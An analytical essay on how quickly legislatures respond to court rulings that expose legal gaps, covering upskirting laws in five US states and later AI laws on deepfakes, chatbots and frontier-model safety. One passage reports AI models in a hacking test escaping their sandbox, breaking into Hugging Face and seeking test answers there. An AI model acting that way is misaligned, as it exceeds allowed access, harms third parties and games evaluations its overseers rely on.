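No legislature has passed a statute in response to the rulings on AI inventors. By contrast, courts in five American states exposed a gap in the law on secretly photographing or filming up women's skirts in public, and all five legislatures closed it between 2 and 297 days later. In four of the states, a court found that the law did not cover this conduct. In Texas, the highest criminal court struck down the statute that prosecutors relied on. Because the gap was almost the same in each state, the differences in timing must come mostly from other factors, which makes these five cases the closest the record has to an experiment.

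### One gap in five states

In August 2010, passengers on a Boston trolley reported Michael Robertson for pointing his phone's camera up women's skirts. The next day, the transit police sent an officer in a dress to sit across from him, and he filmed her. Prosecutors charged him under a 2004 law against secretly photographing someone who is "nude or partially nude". On 5 March 2014, Massachusetts's highest court ruled in *Commonwealth vs. Michael Robertson* that a passenger in a skirt is not partially nude, whatever she wears underneath. The court called a woman's expectation of privacy on a trolley "eminently reasonable" but found that the statute did not protect it. In a footnote, it cited laws in Florida and New York that did, and two bills in the Massachusetts legislature that seemed to address the problem.

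The Suffolk County District Attorney (2014), whose office had lost the case, called for a new law the same day. On 6 March the House passed a bill without a roll call and the Senate passed it 39 to 0. Legislators skipped the public hearing to save time, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mass. upskirt photos now illegal as lawmakers keep their promise* (2014). Governor Deval Patrick signed the bill on 7 March and told reporters, "It shows they can do it when they want to" (Los Angeles Times, *‘Upskirting’ banned in Boston after governor signs bill*, 2014).

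The other four states took months.

| State | Ruling | Time to fix (days) | Days until the legislature sat | Days from then to enactment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 5 March 2014 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Oregon | 5 February 2015 | 125 | 0 | 125 |
| Washington | 19 September 2002 | 235 | 116 | 119 |
| Texas | 17 September 2014 | 274 | 118 | 156 |
| Georgia | 15 July 2016 | 297 | 178 | 119 |

The legislatures of Washington, Texas and Georgia sit for only part of the year, and all three rulings came between sessions. None could have matched Massachusetts unless the governor had called a special session. Excluding the wait for the next session, these three states took about as long as Oregon, whose legislature was already sitting, with all four taking between 119 and 156 days. The calendar therefore explains why Oregon was faster than the other three, but not why Massachusetts was so fast.

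Having a bill already drafted explains less about the speed of a response than one might expect. Oregon legislators filed *House Bill 2596* (Oregon Legislature, 2015) before their session opened and before a trial judge acquitted a man who had photographed up a 13-year-old girl's skirt in a shop. The judge said that "unfortunately" his job was to apply the law, according to Smith (2015), a reporter for The Oregonian. The bill still took the usual four months. Governor Kate Brown signed it on 10 June, a day before a ban on "revenge porn" was signed, according to Eugene Weekly's *State Debates Felony For Privacy Invasion* (2015). Massachusetts also had two bills already drafted, and IPVM's *How Upskirt Surveillance Videos Can Be Legal* reports that an earlier one had stalled until the press covered the ruling.

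Washington's supreme court ruled unanimously that a 1998 voyeurism law did not cover public places. The two defendants had used cameras and videotape in 1999 and 2000, before phones had cameras. Lawyers on both sides expected a quick fix, telling The Seattle Times in *'Upskirt' photographs deemed lewd but legal* (2002) that the legislature would almost certainly change the law. Representative Pat Lantz filed the Washington State Legislature's *An Act Relating to voyeurism* (2003) on 26 December, before the session began. No member of either chamber voted against it.

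The skirt bill stalled anyway because the Senate majority leader, Jim West, was holding up Lantz's bills to make her drop her objections to a cap on medical malpractice awards. The Spokesman-Review's *No longer skirting the issue…* reports that senators passed it after the standoff had made them a laughing stock. West said he had not realised at first that the bill was caught up in the dispute. In Congress, the few people who controlled the timetable similarly held up the genetic discrimination bill despite its near-unanimous support.

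Folding Georgia's upskirting ban into a larger crime bill probably slowed it down, because the ban could not pass until negotiators had settled everything else. The state's Court of Appeals had split six to three over a supermarket employee who filmed up a customer's skirt. The majority read "private place" in the recording statute as a physical location, while the dissenting judges thought it could include a part of the body. Judge Elizabeth Branch wrote for the majority that there was "a gap in Georgia's criminal statutory scheme", according to the Associated Press' *Georgia appeals court says upskirting is not against the law*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the chairman of the House committee responsible for criminal law co-sponsored a bill before the next session. Legislators then put the ban into the larger bill, which combined five separate bills and also dealt with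 carjacking and fentanyl (Krouse and Light, 2018, *SB 104*). The Senate held its final vote just before it adjourned for the year, as Torres (2017) reported in *‘Upskirting’ ban in Georgia is a step closer to becoming law*.

Texas, by contrast, had a statute that covered secret photographs taken in public, provided the photographer meant to arouse or gratify sexual desire. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals struck that provision down 8–1 in *Ex parte Ronald Thompson* (2014), holding that it punished people for their thoughts while taking pictures that would otherwise be protected speech. The state prosecutors' association, TDCAA (2014), objected that using a camera need not count as speech just because a camera can produce speech.

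The legislature could not simply re-enact the old wording. The new bill dropped the reference to desire and covered only images of intimate areas that the victim could reasonably expect to be out of public view, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2015). The state's budget office expected the narrower offence to put fewer people under supervision or in jail. Hardly anyone opposed the bill. The Senate voted 31 to 0 twice, and 144 House members voted for it, according to the enrolled text of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1317*. Texas took 156 days from the opening of its session, slightly longer than the 119 days in Washington and Georgia, so the constitutional ruling seems to have affected the content of the statute more than its timing.

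Only Massachusetts moved faster than the normal pace. Its ruling differed from Oregon's in two ways that probably mattered. It came from the state's highest court, which settled the law statewide, and it made national headlines. Within hours, legislative leaders promised a response, and they were willing to skip the steps that usually take up time. A sitting legislature and an available draft made a two-day statute possible, but Oregon had both and still moved at the normal pace.

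### Twenty-two gaps in one table

The next table combines the rulings from all the fields, along with the Prestel hacking case and Massachusetts. A ruling that affected two legislatures has a row for each. Massachusetts represents all five states so that one small gap does not fill a fifth of the table, although Massachusetts was the fastest of the five. *Thaler v. Vidal* represents all of Stephen Thaler's lawsuits because he made the same arguments in each.

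The table also codes six traits of each case:

- Alarm: the public was worried about the harm around the time of the ruling or soon after.
- Government lost: a prosecutor, minister or agency lost the case or lost a power because of it.
- Answer ready: before the ruling, lawmakers had a draft, an official report, an existing rule or a settled policy to work from.
- Bill moving: a larger bill on a related subject was already in progress or due.
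- Opposed: an industry, a government or a large group of legislators resisted the change.
- Other fix: an agency, court, company or lower level of government gave the losing side most of what it wanted without this legislature's help.

| Ruling | Legislature | Days | Alarm | Government lost | Answer ready | Bill moving | Opposed | Other fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Robertson* (phone photographs) | Massachusetts | 2 | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – |
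| Cloned embryos | UK | 19 | yes | yes | yes | – | – | yes |
| Frozen embryos | Alabama | 19 | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| *Digital Rights Ireland* | UK | 100 | – | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| *Katz* | US | 184 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| *Taylor* | US | 207 | – | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| *Stratton Oakmont* | US | 260 | – | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Microsoft's Irish emails | US | 617 | – | yes | – | – | – | – |
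| *Doe v. Backpage.com* | US | 758 | yes | – | – | – | yes | – |
| *Gold and Schifreen* | UK | 799 | – | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| *LaMacchia* | US | 1,084 | – | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Gene-edited plants | UK, for England | 1,702 | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Gene-edited plants | EU | 2,884 | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
| *Thaler v. Vidal* | US | Open, 1,583 | – | – | – | – | – | yes |
| *Force v. Facebook* | US | Open, over 2,600 | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
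| *Herrick v. Grindr* | US | Open, over 2,800 | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
| *Boggs* | US | Open, over 3,500 | – | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Apple's locked iPhone | US | Open, over 3,900 | yes | yes | – | – | yes | yes |
| *Digital Rights Ireland* | EU | Open, over 4,400 | – | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
| *Myriad* | US | Open, over 4,900 | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
| *Warshak* | US | Open, over 5,800 | – | yes | – | – | yes | yes |
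| *Bernstein* | US | Open, over 10,000 | – | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |

Legislatures have closed 13 of the 22 gaps, in a median of 260 days. With the nine open gaps included, the median is 1,084 days, or about three years, because 11 of the 22 had closed by then and every open gap is already older than that. The median for closed gaps alone is about a quarter as long, so it understates how long a typical repair takes. By the Kaplan–Meier estimate, 39 per cent of gaps are still open after 2,884 days, or nearly eight years.

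The median of 1,084 days depends a good deal on which cases are counted. Adding the other four states that banned skirt photographs lowers it to 758 days, while adding Thaler's other five rulings raises it to 2,884. Adding both groups leaves it at 1,084, partly by coincidence. Leaving out *Boggs*, where the judge never decided the legal question, does not change the median.

The median also combines very different legislatures. Congress accounts for 14 of the 22 gaps and has closed six of them. More than half of its gaps are still open, so it has no median of its own.

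### Which traits separate fast from slow

Seven of the 22 gaps closed within a year. The next table shows how often gaps with and without each trait closed within a year, and how often they closed at all.

| Trait | With it: closed within a year | With it: closed so far | Without it: closed within a year | Without it: closed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
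| Government lost | 5 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Answer ready | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Bill moving | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Opposed | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Other fix | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Parliamentary system (UK) | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 5 of 18 | 9 of 18 |

Opposition has the clearest association with the outcome. Legislatures closed nine of the ten gaps where nobody powerful resisted a change, but only four of the 12 where somebody did. The one unopposed gap they left open was in *Thaler v. Vidal*, where hardly anybody asked for a change. *Katz* is the only opposed case with a quick statute. The Attorney General was against wiretapping, but the push came from Congress and he could not stop it.

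The EU's rules on gene-edited plants show that opposition may delay a statute without preventing it. The European Commission took public comments on its proposal from 7 July to 5 November 2023, whereas Massachusetts went from ruling to signed law in less than two and a half days. The EU had a majority for some change long before it had one for any particular text, because of disputes over patents and over what IP Helpdesk calls sustainability. The case also fits poorly with two other explanations for a faster response, since breeders had no workaround and most national governments came to want a new law, yet the fix still took almost eight years.

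Having an answer ready affected speed more than whether a statute passed at all. Five of the nine gaps with an answer ready closed within a year, compared with two of the other 13. Those two were the Alabama gap, where the statute could be short because it simply granted immunity, and the one exposed by *Stratton Oakmont*, where two congressmen wrote a bill in five weeks. A ready answer seems to speed up legislation only if the people in charge of the timetable accept it. In the slower Prestel case, the Scottish Law Commission had reported ten months before the Lords ruled, but ministers in London wanted to hear from the English commission first.

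Opposition and a ready answer together predicted the speed of response better than either did alone. The five gaps with a ready answer and no strong opposition all closed, after 2, 19, 100, 207 and 799 days. Of the eight gaps with strong opposition and no ready answer, three have closed, the fastest after 758 days.

Congress made its three fastest repairs when a related bill was already in progress: the crime bill after *Katz*, the telecommunications bill after *Stratton Oakmont*, and the aviation and defence bills after *Taylor*. Its other three repairs took 617, 758 and 1,084 days. Congress could in principle attach almost any fix to the annual defence or spending bills, as it eventually did with the CLOUD Act, so the advantage seems to come from a bill whose managers already have a reason to deal with the subject. *Boggs* is a counterexample. The same aviation renewal was due, and senators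 had drafted a clause on who regulates low-flying drones, but states and the drone industry wanted opposite things.

The three fastest statutes, which each took under three weeks, followed rulings that frightened or outraged people, and in each case almost everyone agreed on the remedy, at least for the narrow point the statute dealt with. That agreement was missing in the dispute over Apple's locked iPhone after the San Bernardino attack. The attack had frightened people and the dispute led the news for weeks, but many people were at least as worried about a phone with weakened security as about a locked one. Senators could not write a bill that their own colleagues would introduce.

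Christiansen and Eskridge found in a large sample that Congress overrides rulings against the federal government more often than other rulings. The cases here show only a weak tendency in the same direction. The gap has closed in eight of the 12 cases that governments lost and in five of the other ten.

Governments that lost passed a statute more often when they had no other way to get what they wanted. All seven governments in that position did so, after between 2 and 1,084 days. Of the five cases where the government lost but had another fix, only one produced a statute, the British cloning Act, which ministers pushed through while waiting for an appeal that they went on to win.

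The surveillance cases suggested that legislatures respond faster when the losing side has no workaround, and this holds up reasonably well outside surveillance when the loser is a government. It explains private cases poorly. The plaintiffs in *Herrick* and *Force* had no workaround, and companies that lost patents after *Myriad* did not get them back, yet Congress has not acted for any of them. A government department that loses a power has lawyers who can draft a clause and access to ministers or committee chairmen. Most private losers have neither, and those that do, such as the drug companies, tend to have organised opponents too.

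### Parliaments and divided systems

Britain has closed all four of its gaps in the table, which suggests that parliamentary government leads to faster responses. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice give a better test because they bound Britain and the EU at the same time. After *Digital Rights Ireland*, Parliament replaced the lost powers in 100 days, while the EU has not done so in more than 4,400. After the ruling on gene editing, England had new legislation in 1,702 days and the EU in 2,884. The gene-editing figures understate the difference, since Britain could not depart from EU law until the end of 2020 and legislated 812 days later.

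Both comparisons hold the ruling constant, so they are more convincing than the count alone. In each, a British cabinet with a majority had to persuade far fewer people than the Commission, which needed the support of both a majority of national governments and the European Parliament. But both compare the same two legislatures, so they can't separate the effect of parliamentary government from the other differences between Britain and the EU.

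Parliamentary systems also don't legislate quickly when ministers are content with the existing law. Britain's gap on AI inventors, which is not in the table, has been open for 1,081 days because the government reviewed the rule and decided to keep it. Similarly, Britain took 799 days to legislate after the Prestel case because the government, despite a majority of about a hundred, was not yet sure it wanted a law.

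### Did the fast statutes last?

Of the seven statutes passed within a year, only Britain's data retention Act failed in court, and it was also the only one that restored much of what judges had just ruled against. The wiretap law and Section 230 have lasted for decades, though the courts struck down the indecency rules passed with Section 230. Parliament replaced the cloning Act with a fuller one that kept the ban on implanting cloned embryos. Congress made its drone clause unnecessary ten months later by repealing the bar that had caused the problem. Alabama's immunity law is less than three years old and leaves open whether a frozen embryo is a child.

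The Massachusetts law enacted in two days has survived a serious legal challenge. In July 2015 a man used his phone to film up the sundresses of two teenage girls on the Nantucket ferry. On appeal he argued that the legislature had meant to cover public places but had failed, because nobody can reasonably expect their clothed body to be out of view in public. The Massachusetts Appeals Court rejected this argument in *Commonwealth v. Nascimento* (2017). The law applied "when" a reasonable person would expect not to be seen, and the court held that this word refers to a moment, not a kind of place.

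Massachusetts might have prevented the argument by copying the wording of Washington's 2003 amendment, which applies expressly "whether in a public or private place", according to the summary in Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 1001* (2003). Massachusetts courts took until June 2017, more than three years after the statute passed, to confirm that the law, enacted in two days, worked as intended. That delay was a small drawback of legislating so quickly, and Nascimento's conviction stood.

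The slower statutes were not obviously better. The Computer Misuse Act and the NET Act are both still in force, but prosecutors made little use of FOSTA's new offence, which took 758 days, and a court read it narrowly. Breeders had to wait another two and a half years for regulations before they could use England's law on gene-edited plants. The EU's regulation is too new to judge, and its reach is still being worked out. The British government had to explain it to legislators in Northern Ireland because it falls within the Windsor Framework, the agreement that keeps some EU rules in force there (Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs' *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026)).

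If there is a pattern, it concerns how much a statute tried to do. The fast statutes that lasted best either added one narrow prohibition or restored one specific power. Hurried lawmakers did worst when they tried to keep the old arrangement after a ruling based on fundamental rights. Texas also faced a constitutional objection, but its legislators rewrote the offence to fit what the court had said. That law remains in the state's statutes, and the legislature amended it again in 2025 (Justia's *2025 Texas Statutes* (2025)).

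### Weaknesses in the comparison

The skirt cases show how easily a record like this can miss rulings that did not lead to a statute. All five states legislated, and newspapers covered the rulings partly because a fight over new legislation was likely to follow. A trial judge in a sixth state might have made the same ruling as the Oregon judge, but if no reporter covered it and no legislator introduced a bill, no list would include it.

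The pooled figures are very sensitive to such omissions. One more forgotten gap, open for longer than any of the closed ones, would raise the median from 1,084 days to 1,702. With five more, the median could not be calculated, because more than half of the gaps would still be open when the record ends. Five would not be hard to find, given how many rulings on Section 230 alone Congress has ignored. The 260-day median for closed cases should therefore carry no weight, and even 1,084 days is best read as a lower limit.

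The coding has a different problem, because anyone who fills in the table already knows how each case ended, and opposition is easiest to see when it has succeeded. Campaigners objected to Britain's data retention Act, which has a dash in the opposition column only because the three main parties agreed and no industry resisted. If the bill had failed, the same objections would probably have been coded as a "yes". With that entry changed, eight of nine unopposed gaps and five of 13 opposed ones were closed, so the pattern survives one such change but would not survive many.

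Some of the traits also depend on how long a gap stayed open. A workaround takes weeks or years to appear, and a quick statute forestalls it. The FBI got into the San Bernardino phone about six weeks after the first court order, and the White House took eight months to rewrite the export rules after *Bernstein*. If Congress had waited two more years after *Taylor*, the FAA might have found another way to identify hobbyists' drones, and the case would then look like another in which a workaround made a statute unnecessary. Some of the link between workarounds and open gaps must therefore exist because gaps that stay open longer leave more time for workarounds.

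A fairer test would have people code each ruling from the judgment and the first month's news reports, without telling them what the legislature did next. The coding of three traits would barely change, because anyone could have recorded on the day of the ruling whether the government lost, whether a draft or rule already existed, and whether a related bill was in progress. Alarm is nearly as easy to judge at the time. Hindsight most affects the coding of opposition and other fixes, the two traits that best predict whether a gap closes at all.

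The sample is also small. There are only 22 gaps, two pairs of which share a ruling, while seven yes-or-no traits can combine in 128 ways. If opposition had no connection with whether gaps close, a split as uneven as the one in the table would occur by chance about once in 90 tries. That would be convincing for one trait picked in advance, but with seven to choose from, the chance that at least one would show such a split could be as high as 8 per cent. This calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and the coding was blind, and neither is true.

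The traits also tend to occur together. The same ruling often hurts the government, leaves an existing rule to restore and draws no effective opposition, as *Taylor* did, so counting cases cannot show which of the three sped up the response. The five states offer a better test of cause because the gap and the lack of opposition were roughly the same in each. They support two conclusions that the larger table alone could not. Waiting for a legislature to sit adds months regardless of the other traits, and a sitting legislature with a draft still takes about four months unless its leaders choose to hurry.

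## How fast have legislatures acted on other AI problems so far?

Most AI laws have followed an incident, a lawsuit or a campaign, without a court first ruling that existing law fell short. The times below therefore run from the event that did most to prompt the law or, where a campaign produced it, from the first bill. They are less precise than the day counts measured from rulings.

| Law | Starting point | Enacted | Time taken | Duties begin |
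|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, US | Fake nudes of pupils, October 2023 | 19 May 2025 | About 19 months | Crimes at once, platforms 19 May 2026 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps, EU | Images made with Grok, around New Year 2026 | 8 July 2026 | About 6 months | 2 December 2026 |
| Companion chatbots (SB 243), California | A mother's lawsuit, 22 October 2024 | 13 October 2025 | Just under 12 months | 1 January 2026 |
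| Frontier AI safety (SB 53), California | First bill, 7 February 2024 | 29 September 2025 | About 20 months | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | First bill, March 2025 | December 2025 | About 9 months | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier AI safety, Congress | OpenAI's disclosure of a hack, 21 July 2026 | None | Over 4 months | – |

All five finished laws took less time than the 1,084-day median for gaps that courts exposed. But the table mostly lists successes, and nobody has counted the AI incidents that no legislature acted on.

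### Sexual deepfakes

In October 2023, high school students in Texas and New Jersey used AI to turn classmates' photos into fake nudes. Nearly every state already punished people who shared real intimate pictures without consent, but many of those laws did not cover fakes, and Section 230 protected platforms that did not remove the images, whether real or fake.

Senators introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December without a recorded vote, and congressional leaders added it to a year-end spending bill. After Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked the spending bill for unrelated reasons, the leaders shortened the bill and dropped the act, which expired when that Congress ended. The new Senate passed it again in February 2025, the House followed by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April, and Trump signed it on 19 May, about five months after the leaders dropped it from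 the spending bill.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including computer-made "digital forgeries", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Platforms had a year to set up a system for people to request the removal of such images of themselves, and must now remove the images within 48 hours of a request.

The EU moved faster because it already had a bill in progress. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, mostly to postpone some of the Act's duties. The proposal did not include a ban on nudification apps. Around New Year, people began using Musk's chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs posted on X. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) attributes the ban to the global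 outrage that followed. In March the European Parliament added a ban to its version, according to its announcement *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament reached a deal with national governments on 7 May.

The whole amendment took 231 days from proposal to signature, compared with 1,078 days for the regulation on gene-edited plants. Negotiators on the AI amendment faced a deadline because the duties that companies wanted to postpone were due to start on 2 August 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports that the EU published the final text nine days before that date.

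Companies may no longer sell AI systems in the EU that are designed to make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, or that lack reasonable safeguards against such use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A 2024 EU directive had already required member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes, but it gave them until June 2027 and did not cover the companies that supply the tools.

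Britain legislated before the EU. In June 2025 Parliament made it an offence to create such an image, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until early 2026, after the Grok images had spread. It therefore did not apply to images made that January.

### Chatbots and children

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company on 22 October 2024. In January 2025 California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on "companion" chatbots, and Garcia campaigned for it. The bill was close to final passage in August 2025 when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide.

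Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, 356 days after Garcia's suit and 48 days after the Raines'. Counting from the Raines' suit, the more famous case, would make California look about seven times as fast. The law requires operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to regularly remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine. Anyone an operator injures by breaking the law can sue.

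Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, the same day. It would have kept children off companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter* (2025) quotes the bill's finding that letting children use chatbots without adequate protections was "a reckless social experiment". Newsom thought the bill was so broad that it might keep minors off these products altogether. On 10 September 2026 he signed 13 more bills meant to protect children from technology (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

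No court had said that existing law failed these families. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech. State attorneys general have since sued under existing law too. Florida was the first, on 1 June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes the case as one about deceptive practices, which states have long been able to punish. By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to children or dangerous advice to adults (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep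 improving it. If the states win, they will have less reason to ask for new statutes. If they lose because consumer law does not cover what a chatbot tells a user, the ruling will expose a legal gap, and the legislative response can be timed from that date.

### Safety rules for the most powerful models

No incident prompted California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. It would have required developers to test the largest models for catastrophic risks, be able to shut them down and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue developers. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Pho (2026) writes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening. Governor Gavin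 Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after industry lobbying by dropping safety and liability provisions. Wiener told a reporter he had worked with the governor to write something "that he would sign", so these concessions were probably why the governor signed it.

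The law did not cover the first major incident after it took effect, which came less than seven months later. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sealed environment, with their safety filters off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the only service connecting the environment to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

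OpenAI did not have to report any of this under SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The vetoed bill might have required a report. It would have made developers report a model acting on its own if the behaviour demonstrably raised the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, though it is debatable whether this hack did. Wiener at first told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong, but by September he was saying that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

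New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. From 1 January 2027, large developers must report serious incidents in New York within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California allows. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, less than two years after Newsom rejected mandatory audits in California. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote that month that SB 315 was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits will start in 2028.

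California has since moved towards outside checks too. On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both and OpenAI supported them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, before the Hugging Face hack. The register does not have to exist until 2029, and neither law changes what companies must report.

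The governor responded faster than the legislature. On 18 September, 59 days after OpenAI's disclosure, he ordered state agencies to develop safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). Legislators could not have amended SB 53 that week because their session had ended on 31 August, and the next one opens on 7 December.

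### Congress and the fight over state laws

Congress has discussed licensing powerful AI models since 2023, when OpenAI supported the idea, but has passed no law on the subject. It has passed few AI laws of any kind. In December 2025, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. That month's defence act also included rules on how the military and intelligence agencies use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

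Members of Congress introduced AI bills within days of the Hugging Face hack. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, according to The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter. The same day, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers transparency, incident reporting and outside evaluation. They had published a draft of its main provisions seven weeks earlier, before the hack, an interval that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. Progress then slowed, and although House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, none had reached the floor (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, members told reporters that none of three competing bills was moving, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI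 kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

By 4 December there were three serious proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
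| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval needed before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for harm to third parties |

Only the SAFE draft has a Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. All three will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to start over, as the sponsors of the TAKE IT DOWN Act did.

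Part of the delay comes from a dispute over whether federal law should override state laws. Developers complain that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow. Supporters of the state laws reply that nobody else is making rules. In May 2025 the House put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The California Attorney General had told congressional leaders that a technology changing this fast needed the flexibility states can provide. Republican leaders tried and failed later that year to put an override into the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

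Unlike drone registration after *Taylor*, the override faced large, well-organised opposition, so it failed even though the two bills meant to carry it passed.

The next version, the Great American AI Act, was narrower. This June 2026 draft, from which Obernolte and Trahan took the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal safety framework so far but, as written, worse than no law, because its override went too far. None of the three December proposals would displace stronger state laws. This removes one objection to a federal statute, but also removes what the industry most wanted in return for accepting one.

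The White House has acted without waiting for Congress, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval rule as a formal version of what the administration already does. Such an arrangement could make a statute seem unnecessary, as the relaxed encryption export rules did after *Bernstein*, or it could give Congress something to copy. Unlike those rules, it does not give companies a freedom they had asked for, so the companies themselves may want Congress to settle its limits.

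### Enacted but postponed

The same EU amendment that banned nudification apps also delayed the AI Act's central duties. The Act became law on 13 June 2024. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or police investigations, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. They will now apply on 2 December 2027, 1,267 days after enactment. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

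The Commission argued that companies could not comply without technical standards that European standards bodies had not finished. It presented the change as part of an effort to make Europe more competitive (European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026)). Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the aim was legal certainty and that the Act's structure remained intact (European Parliament's *AI Act*). Other parts of the Act started on time. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes have had to carry a label (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)).

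Time to fix leaves all of this out, which matters more for AI statutes than for the Computer Misuse Act because AI statutes often set duties that take effect years later, leaving companies time to ask for more time.

### Training data: the ROSS ruling

Apart from the rulings on inventors and authors, the AI ruling that came closest to exposing a legal gap was issued on 29 September 2026. ROSS Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of a judgment's points of law, in Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that copyright protects the headnotes and that ROSS's use was not "fair use", the exception that allows some copying without permission. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes it as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training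 can be fair use.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court did not think it had found a gap in the law and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". It stressed that ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for much the same purpose. Critics dispute how ordinary the result is. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. That doctrine could well apply to a headnote that states a rule of law in one sentence.

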